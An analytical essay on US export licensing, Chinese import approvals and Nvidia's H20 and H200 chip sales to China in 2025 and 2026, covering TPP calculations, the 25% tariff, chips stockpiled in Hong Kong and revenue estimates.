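# Chinese AI chips and the late arrival of Nvidia's H200 in China

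## The argument, the chips and the two governments' permissions

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips used to train and run most of the world's large AI models. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted which ones it may sell to China, and has changed the rules several times. In December 2025 President Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful but no longer new chip, to approved Chinese customers. The chips did not reach the Chinese mainland in any number until eight months later. The first batches, about 10,000 chips each, went to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, a summary of Financial Times reporting by the technology site Tom's Hardware.

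Two days later, on 21 August 2026, the same site carried a blunt verdict on the news. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, judged it "already too late for Nvidia", since "homemade chips corner the China market". Others had got there earlier. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary that the Washington think tank published in June, before those deliveries, held that American companies had lost the Chinese AI chip market for good. The argument runs together three claims that could be true or false separately:

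- Chinese-designed chips now take most of the AI chip sales in China.
- They would go on doing so even if Nvidia's chips could enter freely.
- The United States has therefore lost leverage, meaning the ability to change what China can do, or chooses to do, by granting or withholding technology.

James's headline states the claim about sales directly, and "too late" implies the claim about freer imports. The further claim about leverage comes more from Brookings than from James.

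Counting can settle whether Chinese chips dominate sales, although the answer may depend on whether one counts chips, money or computing power. The effect of freer imports is harder to judge because nobody has seen them. Chinese companies have not been able to buy H200s at will, so a low Nvidia share may reflect that barrier and be very little evidence of what buyers want. Trump said in May that China had bought none "because they chose not to", but the Chinese government and the companies it regulates seem to want different things. Brookings itself grants that Chinese AI developers "would be delighted to access more compute from U.S. chips". According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, the Chinese case for buying H200s is that Chinese firms have the engineers and the ideas but lack computing power at scale.

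BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* counters that Chinese companies managed well without Nvidia, and points to LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that runs entirely on general-purpose processors. LineShine is impressive, but it is weak evidence about which chips ByteDance would order if it could order any.

Brookings offers a better reason to think that a lead gained under protection could outlast the protection. In the early 2000s China kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic card payments while its own network, UnionPay, was still worse. Mastercard got its licence in 2020 and processed its first domestic transaction in 2024, by which time UnionPay had caught up. The parallel is suggestive, but I would not rely on it heavily, because Chinese chipmakers have to catch up with Nvidia, which keeps releasing faster chips, whereas card services change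 slowly.

Neither claim necessarily means that Washington has leverage. If Beijing turns away chips its companies badly need, Washington gains little by offering them, but Washington can still slow Chinese AI by withholding other things. If Chinese companies can do without Nvidia, withholding achieves little as well. Hsiao (2026), in *What China's rumored limited reopening to Nvidia's H200 implies*, saw the same two forces, American export leverage and the Chinese drive for self-reliance, behind Beijing's import decisions in July.

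### What an AI accelerator does

An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do arithmetic with them. Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *A Guide to AI TOPS and NPU Performance Metrics* describes the basic step, the multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. An accelerator performs huge numbers of these steps at once.

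Training sets the model's parameters. The chips run text through the model, measure how badly it predicted each next word, trace the error back to the individual parameters and adjust them all slightly. They repeat this over trillions of words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or a piece of one), so a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. One H200 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, a fairly ordinary assumption, would need about 500 years. Ten thousand of them would need 18 days if they could exchange their adjustments quickly enough to stay synchronized, so fast chips with slow links between them make a poor training cluster.

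Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, depends heavily on memory speed. To produce one token, the processor has to read every parameter from memory. At one byte each, 70 billion parameters fill 70 gigabytes. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips beside the processor that deliver 4.8 terabytes per second. Reading all the parameters once takes about 15 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for that token takes less than a tenth of a millisecond. When serving a single user, the chip therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory.

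Operators get round this by handling many users' requests together, so that one reading of the parameters serves them all, but each extra user takes up memory. In Nvidia's own comparison, for example, the H200 ran a 70-billion-parameter model 1.9 times as fast as the older H100, although the two chips have the same peak arithmetic speed. The H200 has 1.4 times the memory bandwidth and nearly twice the capacity, and in that test it handled 32 requests at a time against the H100's 8.

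Software also ties buyers to Nvidia. Programs run on its chips through a layer called CUDA, and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms group, has its own layer, CANN, for its Ascend accelerators. Code tuned for one does not automatically run well on the other, so a buyer who changes chips also pays for months of rewriting and testing. Li (2026), in *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI*, read Beijing's readiness to admit some H200s as a sign of how strong the tie to CUDA remains.

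### How the US rules measure a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, issued its first general rule on AI chips for China in October 2022. BIS wanted to hold back Chinese military modernisation and surveillance, and it also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. The rule covered a chip only if it combined fast arithmetic with links of at least 600 gigabytes per second. *Where the Chips Fall*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes how Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed but slowed the links to make the A800 and H800, which it could legally sell in China. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, BIS decided that the original controls still let China have chips that trained models almost as well as the best. In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test, which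 brought the A800 and H800 under the controls, and added a test of performance density, meaning arithmetic power per square millimetre of chip. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to do the work of one forbidden one.

The 2023 rule rests on a measure that BIS calls total processing performance, or TPP. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) is:

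TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulates, in trillions per second, and bit length is the size of the numbers it multiplies. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets usually include that factor already, so one can simply multiply the advertised operations per second by the number of bits.

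There is one trap. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H200 at 16 bits, but the datasheet from Nvidia (2026) marks the figure "with sparsity", which assumes that the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. BIS does not allow that assumption. The calculation therefore goes:

1. Halve the advertised figure: 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion operations per second.
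2. Multiply by the bit length: 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

The chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but the numbers are half as long, so its TPP is the same. The 2023 rule put data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in its most restricted class, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 also fell into that class if its performance density was at least 5.92, which means a chip area of about 270 square millimetres or less.

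TPP does not account for memory, which matters when judging the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the H20 has fewer processing cores than the H100 from which it derives but keeps fast memory, which suits it to inference. It is therefore weak for training, as its low TPP suggests, but considerably better for running models.

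Nvidia's H20 is much weaker than its H200, though both belong to the Hopper generation. PC Gamer's *China reportedly approves imports of Nvidia's H200 GPU* calls the H200 the "full-fat version" and the H20 the cut-down one. The next generation, Blackwell, is stronger than either, and Rubin follows Blackwell. Engadget's *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips* points out that the H200 was already two years old when Trump cleared it. Even unrestricted H200 sales would have left Chinese buyers behind the newest American hardware.

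### Two permissions for one chip

Nvidia needs a US export licence to ship an H200 to a named company in mainland China, and the company needs a separate Chinese import approval to bring it in. Much of the confusion in news about the H200 comes from treating one of these permissions as if it covered both steps.

In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed American licensing policy. BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse applications of this kind. It now considers each one on its merits if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira,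 2026) reports that the telecoms maker ZTE joined the licensed buyers in July, that Blackwell remained off limits, and that Beijing would have the final say.

Beijing exercises that say through the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, which reviews every H200 purchase individually. While American officials at BIS worry about how China could use the chips, Chinese officials are concerned about the effect on domestic chipmakers. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports that early in 2026 Beijing was considering requiring companies to buy a quota of domestic chips with each H200 order.

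The situation was hard to follow from headlines alone. Early in the year, Engadget's *China finally approves the first batch of NVIDIA H200 AI GPU imports* relayed a Reuters report that Beijing had agreed to admit several hundred thousand chips. In mid-May, TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) described about ten Chinese companies that had US licences but no chips. In July, Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026) reported that the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler had told Congress of only a "very small quantity" of deliveries. In November, a House of Representatives committee released records of US licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, with entries marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips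 for China* (2026). Mistaking that total for sales would give the impression that Nvidia had recaptured a large part of the market.

The distinction also matters to the argument that the H200 came too late. If Chinese companies buy domestic chips because Washington has refused a licence and they cannot legally import American ones, a change in American policy might win some of them back. It may have no effect if Beijing is refusing the import, and sales figures do not show which government is responsible.

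Hong Kong lies outside the mainland's customs border, so a Chinese company with a US licence can take delivery there without Beijing's approval for import into the mainland. Engineers on the mainland can then use the chips over a network, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. Beijing prefers this arrangement for most of the H200s that Washington has licensed. "Delivered to China" can therefore mean delivered to a data centre in Hong Kong. Deliveries to Hong Kong or the mainland may also bring Nvidia little business. After the August shipments, the company still forecast no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026). By 18 November it had stopped selling AI chips to China altogether, with US approval still in place, as Bloomberg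 reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

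## The H20 in 2025: a permitted chip that Beijing turned away

The H20 was the first Nvidia chip that Washington cleared and Beijing then held back, before the H200. Chinese companies had been buying it in very large numbers. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that Nvidia would ship over a million H20s to China in 2024 for more than $12 billion (TechNode, 2024), and Brookings puts the year's sales at $12–15 billion. These outside estimates fit what is known of Nvidia's accounts. Liu, in *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*, gives its total sales in China as $17 billion for the year to January 2025, and 德正 (2025), writing for DW, attributes 80% of Nvidia's Chinese revenue to the H20. Together, these figures imply H20 sales of about $13.6 billion.

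Buyers paid this for a chip with less than 15% of the H100's AI performance, according to TechNode. They wanted it mainly for running models, which was its strength. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released cheap and very capable models, and demand for chips to run them jumped. Tencent, ByteDance and the e-commerce group Alibaba all raised their H20 orders, according to a Reuters report cited by Fortune (2025).

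Fear of a ban also drove the orders. Nikkei Asia's unnamed sources, in an article carried by KrASIA, said that the three companies had begun preparing in 2024 for Washington to cut them off, and had asked Nvidia for about a million chips, roughly a year's supply, by the end of May 2025. One of them valued these rush orders at over $12 billion, while Liu's sources, also unnamed, put all Chinese H20 orders in the first quarter at $16 billion or more. Some of the buying in early 2025 was therefore stockpiling, and the totals overstate what the companies would have bought in an ordinary quarter.

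### The American ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future". Nvidia (2025) told investors that the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The TPP measure doesn't include either kind of bandwidth. US officials justified the requirement by citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

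Nvidia had built up stock and ordered components for a chip with few customers elsewhere. It first expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion, the figure Brookings uses for the write-off. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to the results Nvidia (2025) published in May. In the quarter those results covered, the company sold $4.6 billion of H20s and failed to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

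In July the US government reversed its position. Nvidia announced that it would restart H20 sales to China, and US officials began reviewing licence applications late in the month. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025) cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips, because existing stock could not meet Chinese demand. Nvidia had just written off $4.5 billion of H20s, so it is unlikely to have ordered more without expecting to sell them.

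The licences came with an unusual price. After a meeting between Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed in August to give the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips, as Egypt Independent describes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies, but Fortune (2025) reported that no regulation yet required the payment and that Nvidia had warned of possible litigation over it. In November Nvidia was still describing an official "expectation" of 15% or more, with no published rule. (For the H200, Washington turned to a 25% charge.)

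Egypt Independent blames the missing rules for the lack of shipments in Nvidia's second quarter, but that quarter ended on 27 July, before the revenue-share deal in August. The missing rules may well have caused some delay after that, but they did not block every sale, because Nvidia shipped a few licensed H20s in the following months while the rules were still unpublished.

### What Nvidia sold after the reversal

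Brookings writes that after the reversal "Nvidia never sold any H20 chips". Nvidia's own accounts contradict this, though the sales were tiny.

| Nvidia's quarter ending | H20 revenue |
|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion, all before the licence requirement |
| 27 July 2025 | None from customers based in China; about $650 million from one customer elsewhere |
| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million |
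| 25 January 2026 | About $10 million |

The July-quarter figures come from Nvidia's results (Nvidia, 2025). In its filing for the October quarter, Nvidia attributes about $50 million to the licences granted in August. In its annual report, it puts the total under those licences at about $60 million (*Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*), which leaves roughly $10 million for the last quarter.

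At the 2024 average of about $12,000 a chip, $60 million buys some 5,000 H20s. That sum is just over 1% of what Nvidia had sold in the few months before the ban, and a 15% share would have brought the US Treasury $9 million. Brookings is therefore literally wrong, though right about the scale. The error matters a little because even a few sales show that Beijing's refusal was not yet total, or at least that some licensed customers could get round it.

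These figures cover only part of Nvidia's Chinese business. Customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, still brought it nearly $3 billion in the October quarter, down from $8.1 billion a year earlier. That total includes all products, including gaming chips, regardless of where Nvidia shipped them.

Nvidia had hoped for far more. In August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said in Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that the company could ship $2–5 billion of H20s in the October quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased. (Nvidia's financial year runs almost a year ahead of the calendar.) Three months later, in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress reported that large orders "never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and a more competitive Chinese market. Competition probably contributed, but it does not usually eliminate nearly all of a product's sales within half a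 year on its own.

### The security allegation

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20. A backdoor is a hidden way to bypass a system's security controls. The regulator feared that someone in the United States could use one to track the chips or switch them off.

In its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to carry tracking features. It also said unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "already mature".

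The first claim is true. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill in May to require location checks on controlled chips, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July recommended exploring them as a way to catch smuggling. But the bill is poor evidence that the H20 already had such a feature. If anything, it suggests the opposite, since Congress has little reason to mandate what Nvidia has already built in. The claim about mature technology would be more serious, but the statement named no expert and described no mechanism. Even if a company could build a remote switch, that does not show that it put one in this chip.

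State media went further than the regulator. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, said a hardware backdoor could allow "remote shutdown", while the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs" from Nvidia, according to Arab News' *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Yuyuan Tantian also made two complaints unrelated to security, that the H20 was neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and concluded that "we certainly have the option not to buy it", as quoted in The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*.

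Nvidia denied the allegation on the day of the summons and then at length in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argued that a secret switch would be dangerous because any hacker who found it could use it. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. This is a good argument against building backdoors, but it cannot prove that none exists, and an outsider would find that very hard to prove about any modern processor.

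Paul Triolo, a China technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor, according to a press report quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's security blog post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The commenter added that a shutdown command has to reach the chip by radio or cable, and that a careful operator can block both. This defence works better for an isolated government system than for ByteDance, whose data centres have to be connected to the outside world.

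The published evidence does not support the allegation about the H20 itself. The worry about later chips was more reasonable, because American politicians were openly proposing to put location checks in them.

### When Beijing changed course

The summons was neither a ban nor a penalty under Chinese law, and quieter instructions probably did more to deter buyers. On 12 August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that over "the past few weeks" Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. The guidance was strongest for government and national security work but extended beyond it.

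This puts the visible change in late July or early August 2025, within weeks of the American reversal. The last large purchases were in early April. Between those dates, nobody in China could legally buy an H20 from Nvidia, so Beijing had no purchases to stop and may have decided against the chip at any point in those three months.

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the H20 in favour of domestic chips, through guidance rather than a ban. Companies evidently felt free to disregard the guidance, given the size of their orders the following winter. Beijing pushed harder in the summer of 2025, and this time companies obeyed.

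An American permission counts as too late if it arrived after Beijing had begun to enforce its own refusal. By that test, the H20's reprieve in July 2025 was at most weeks late, and Trump's clearance of the H200 in December was about four months late. ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives the same order of events for the H200, with Beijing already promoting domestic chips when Trump agreed to the sales.

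This is a narrower claim than the one in James's headline, that homemade chips are cornering the market. In the summer of 2025, Chinese chips had not yet eliminated demand for Nvidia's. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI chips, had just increased its revenue about 44-fold, but only to $402.7 million for half a year (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had sold more than eleven times that amount in H20s in less than one quarter. Huawei was much larger than Cambricon, but Nvidia's new order with TSMC still suggests considerable unmet demand.

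### A reaction, or a policy waiting for its moment?

One explanation is that American actions led China to refuse the chip. Washington had permitted the H20, banned it once Chinese companies depended on it, and permitted it again three months later at a price. Brookings argues that Chinese officials concluded the same would happen with any American chip their companies came to rely on. Bessent and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, also said publicly that the H20 was not an advanced chip and that selling it could help hold back Huawei in China. Geopolitechs reports that Chinese scepticism about the chip rose sharply after these remarks, and that China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the ban to be lifted.

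The other explanation is that Beijing had long wanted to replace foreign chips and used the first good opportunity. Its programmes to replace them predate the controls of October 2022. In 2014 the Chinese government issued a national plan for the chip industry and set up a state investment fund, usually called the Big Fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round. *Made in China 2025*, an industrial plan issued in 2015, aimed for 70% domestic supply of core components and materials by 2025. Huawei announced its Ascend chips in October 2018, before the United States cut the company off from American technology in 2019. The Associated Press dates the rush for self-sufficiency to that cut-off. The urgency may well have begun then, but the government had been pursuing self-sufficiency since at least 2014.

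Still, these programmes were in place throughout 2024, when Chinese companies bought about a million H20s. A wish for self-reliance therefore does not by itself explain why Beijing acted in August 2025 and not a year earlier.

Other Chinese measures against American chip companies are hard to assign to either explanation. In 2023 the internet regulator failed the American memory maker Micron in a security review, which barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying its products. That could have been retaliation for the 2022 controls or help for Chinese memory makers. Beijing also opened an antitrust investigation of Nvidia in late 2024, before the H20 ban. According to a summary of Nvidia's annual report by Game Industry Library (2026), the preliminary finding was that Nvidia had broken the terms of China's approval of its purchase of the networking company Mellanox by supplying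 the degraded chips that US rules required. A government that wanted no Nvidia chips at all would have little reason to make that complaint, so it looks more like a bargaining tool.

Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations predict different things. If Beijing was reacting to American unreliability, a long and binding supply commitment from Washington should soften its refusal, even while Chinese chips are improving. If it was protecting its own industry, it should relax the refusal when domestic chips run short and tighten it when they are plentiful, whatever Washington promises. Dated internal documents would also help. For example, a schedule for phasing out Nvidia written before April 2025 would be strong evidence that Beijing was protecting its industry.

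The guidance of September 2024 is some evidence for that, because it came before the ban and the reversal that supposedly provoked the refusal. But the guidance was weak, and the American ban seems the most likely reason Beijing could later enforce something stronger. The ban had already stopped the purchases, so Chinese officials only had to keep them from resuming. It had also given companies a practical reason to distrust Nvidia's supply, which years of official encouragement had not done. The largest buyers also had fresh stock from their rush orders. At $12,000 per chip, Nvidia's H20 sales between late January and early April 2025 come to nearly 400,000 chips, which would have made a refusal that summer considerably easier to bear.

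## The H200 from licence to halt, December 2025 to November 2026

On 8 December 2025, four months after Beijing began steering companies away from the H20, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to China. The US government would take a 25% fee, and the offer also covered AMD's comparable MI325X, according to a law-firm briefing on JD Supra. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report on AsiaOne, says the decision followed a summit between Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang.

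Washington gave mainly commercial reasons. Trump said the policy would "support American jobs" and benefit taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said in a bureau statement that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Both benefits depend on Chinese companies receiving the chips, and some in Washington already doubted that they would. Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* on 13 January that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, thought China was "rejecting" the H200.

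### What the January rule required

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the announcement into a rule that took effect on 15 January 2026. The H200 falls within the rule's performance limits, but the exporter must also make nine sets of certifications. Without them, BIS still applies its earlier presumption that it will refuse a licence.

The relaxation covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences to send the same chips to China from a third country, to transfer them between users in China, or to supply them to a Chinese company's data centre outside China. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring each chip into the United States before selling it to a Chinese customer under the new policy.

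An independent laboratory then tests a sample from the shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal. BIS said in its press statement that the tests would verify "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to check only specifications such as processing performance and memory capacity. The test would therefore not address the worry about backdoors that China's internet regulator had raised over the H20, and the compulsory stop in an American laboratory might even make that worry worse.

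The rule also caps export volume. For each chip model, the total computing power exported to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to users in the United States. The count runs from the model's first commercial shipments there to the date of the application. Within a single model this is the same as counting chips, so Nvidia would need to have shipped 1.2 million H200s to American users before it could license 600,000 for China. The cap on H200s will more or less stop rising once American customers have moved on to Blackwell and Rubin.

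Nvidia also has to show that the exports will not delay any American order for any of its advanced chips, and that production for China will not take factory capacity from such orders. This is an awkward promise because Nvidia cannot meet demand. In August, in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Colette Kress said that she expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of the 2028 financial year. The promise is presumably easier to make for H200s that Nvidia has already built.

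The remaining conditions concern the buyer. Military and weapons-related users must not receive the chips or use them over a network. The exporter must describe the security of the buyer's site and how the buyer screens its own customers, and must give BIS a list of any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

A further condition applies to buyers that rent out computing power, as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent all do. Unless BIS agrees, they must not transfer the weights (the finished parameters) of a model trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence application. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models. Read literally, the condition would stop it from doing so without BIS's agreement if it had trained the model on licensed H200s, but not if it had used Chinese chips. The rule does not mention openly published models, so BIS may not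 have intended to restrict them.

### How the 25% fee became a tariff

Washington chose to collect its share of H200 sales through a tariff, a more conventional method than the one it had used for the H20. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the government raised tariffs on imported chips when it revised the export rule, using the same performance thresholds for both. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) also describes a parallel measure. The tariff is 25%, and it applies to Nvidia's Chinese orders because the chips have to pass through the United States.

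The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government charges the chips on their way in. A legal H200 takes the following route:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia brings it into the United States, where the 25% tariff applies.
2. An American laboratory tests a sample from the shipment.
3. Nvidia exports the chip under a BIS licence that names the Chinese buyer.
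4. If the NDRC approves the purchase, the chip can enter the mainland. If it does not, the chip can go no further than Hong Kong.

The charge is a tariff, due when the chips enter the United States, though press reports often describe it as a cut of every sale. The US government can therefore collect it on chips that China never admits. On Nvidia's Chinese sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, a full 25% would come to $600 million, although the taxed value may differ from the final price.

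Kress told investors in August that H200 sales to China were lowering Nvidia's average profit margin. She did not say why, but a tariff would have that effect if Nvidia absorbed some of it.

### Licences without deliveries

The ten or so companies that Washington had licensed by May, including Alibaba and the online retailer JD.com, could not yet take delivery because the NDRC was not approving their purchases. Beijing softened its position a little in July. The technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy a limited number of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted the companies to prioritise Chinese chips for inference. Reuters relayed these details in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*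 (2026).

Beijing seems to have been protecting domestic chipmakers, with exceptions where their products fell short. It had rejected the H20, whose main strength was inference, but was now prepared to admit a few H200s for training, where Reuters judged that Chinese chips could not yet match them. If Beijing had simply lost trust in American supply, it would have had less reason to treat training and inference differently.

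Deliveries remained tiny until the August shipments to ByteDance and Tencent. The Financial Times put these at about 10,000 chips each, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November, one of Reuters' sources said several major internet companies had each obtained about that many.

Washington had allowed each company to buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to the Financial Times. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, enough for a useful training cluster but only about a tenth of the limit.

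### Why so many chips stopped in Hong Kong

US export rules have treated Hong Kong as part of China since December 2020. Nvidia therefore needs the same kind of licence to deliver an H200 to Hong Kong as to Shenzhen, and the chip counts towards the same cap. Only the Chinese import approval depends on whether the chip goes to Hong Kong or the mainland.

Beijing made use of this difference by steering most of each company's allowance to Hong Kong, as the Financial Times reported in August. In principle this suits both sides, because the companies get computing power and their mainland data centres remain a market for Chinese chips.

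By November the chips were piling up. Reuters' sources put the stock in Hong Kong at about 600,000, awaiting shipment to the mainland, while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports. The published counts during 2026 differ in what they cover:

| Number of chips | What the number covers | Original report |
|---|---|---|
| More than 879,000 | Nvidia and AMD chips with US licences | House committee records, November |
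| Fewer than 200,000 | H200s that Beijing might approve in total | The Information, July |
| About 500,000 | H200s that Nvidia held, largely built for Chinese customers | Financial Times, August |
| About 600,000 | H200s stored in Hong Kong | Reuters, November |
| About 10,000 per company | H200s that several Chinese companies had obtained | Financial Times, August; Reuters, November |

The Financial Times reported in August that Nvidia held 500,000 chips, and Tom's Hardware's summary of that report gives no location. Reuters reported 600,000 in Hong Kong in November and did not identify the owner. The two stocks probably overlap heavily, so adding them to get 1.1 million would almost certainly count many chips twice. The figures also don't show that the stock grew by 100,000 between August and November, because some of Nvidia's chips may have been outside Hong Kong in August and some of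 those in Hong Kong in November may have belonged to customers.

On either count, the stock was far larger than Beijing's reported limit. Even if Beijing had admitted 200,000 chips from the Hong Kong stock, 400,000 would have remained.

Hong Kong could not have run them all. The headline on the Tom's Hardware article states that the city "can't power them", and a rough calculation supports this. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H200 server, the DGX H200, at up to 10.2 kilowatts. That is about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, of which the H200 itself takes 0.7 and the rest goes to the server's other processors, networking and fans. Cooling and electrical losses add roughly a third in an efficient data centre, which brings the total to about 1.7 kilowatts. Then:

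600,000 chips × 1.7 kilowatts = 1,020,000 kilowatts, or about 1 gigawatt

Hong Kong has about 581 megawatts of installed data-centre capacity, a little over half of what the chips would need with cooling, and much of it already serves other customers. Operators often quote capacity for the computing equipment alone, but even without cooling the chips would need about 765 megawatts, more than the city has. One company's full allowance of 100,000 chips would use 170 megawatts with cooling, or 29% of the city's capacity.

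Hong Kong can therefore run tens of thousands of H200s, but not several hundred thousand without a great deal of new construction. Until then, most of the stock has to sit in storage or go elsewhere. Beijing's preference for Hong Kong left most of the chips switched off, even though it seems a generous way to give companies computing power.

### What Nvidia earned from the licences

Nvidia's accounts are firmer evidence than the unnamed sources, although they show revenue rather than the number of chips sold. Kress said on the August call that H200 sales to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. That puts those sales below $890 million.

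Sales rose considerably in the next quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the three months to 25 October, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne. That was 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter, and about half of what it had earned from H20s in its last quarter before the American ban of April 2025. H200 sales were still far larger than the roughly $60 million of H20s that Nvidia sold under licence after that ban.

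Estimating how many chips $2.4 billion represents requires a price for the H200, but Nvidia does not publish one and its customers pay different prices. The best available guide is the Chinese resale market. Reuters reported that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland at the end of October, about three times its price a year earlier. The earlier price was therefore around 2 million yuan, or 250,000 yuan per chip including a share of the rest of the server. That is about $37,500 at late-2026 exchange rates.

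Dividing $2.4 billion by $37,500 gives about 64,000 chips. The true number is probably higher, because the United States still barred H200 exports to China in October 2025, so the price then would have included a smuggler's or middleman's profit. At $25,000 a chip, for example, the same revenue would represent 96,000 chips. The number could also be lower, because "data centre products" may include equipment other than chips.

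ByteDance's and Tencent's reported deliveries total 20,000 chips. If those were all of the quarter's sales, Nvidia would have charged $120,000 a chip, more than the inflated street price in October. Reuters reported that "several" companies received 10,000 each, which could mean 30,000 to 60,000 chips. Nvidia therefore probably sold more H200s to China that quarter than the reported mainland deliveries account for, perhaps by anywhere from a few thousand to several tens of thousands. No published figures reconcile the two counts. Nvidia's total does not separate Hong Kong from the mainland, and some of the August deliveries may belong to the previous quarter.

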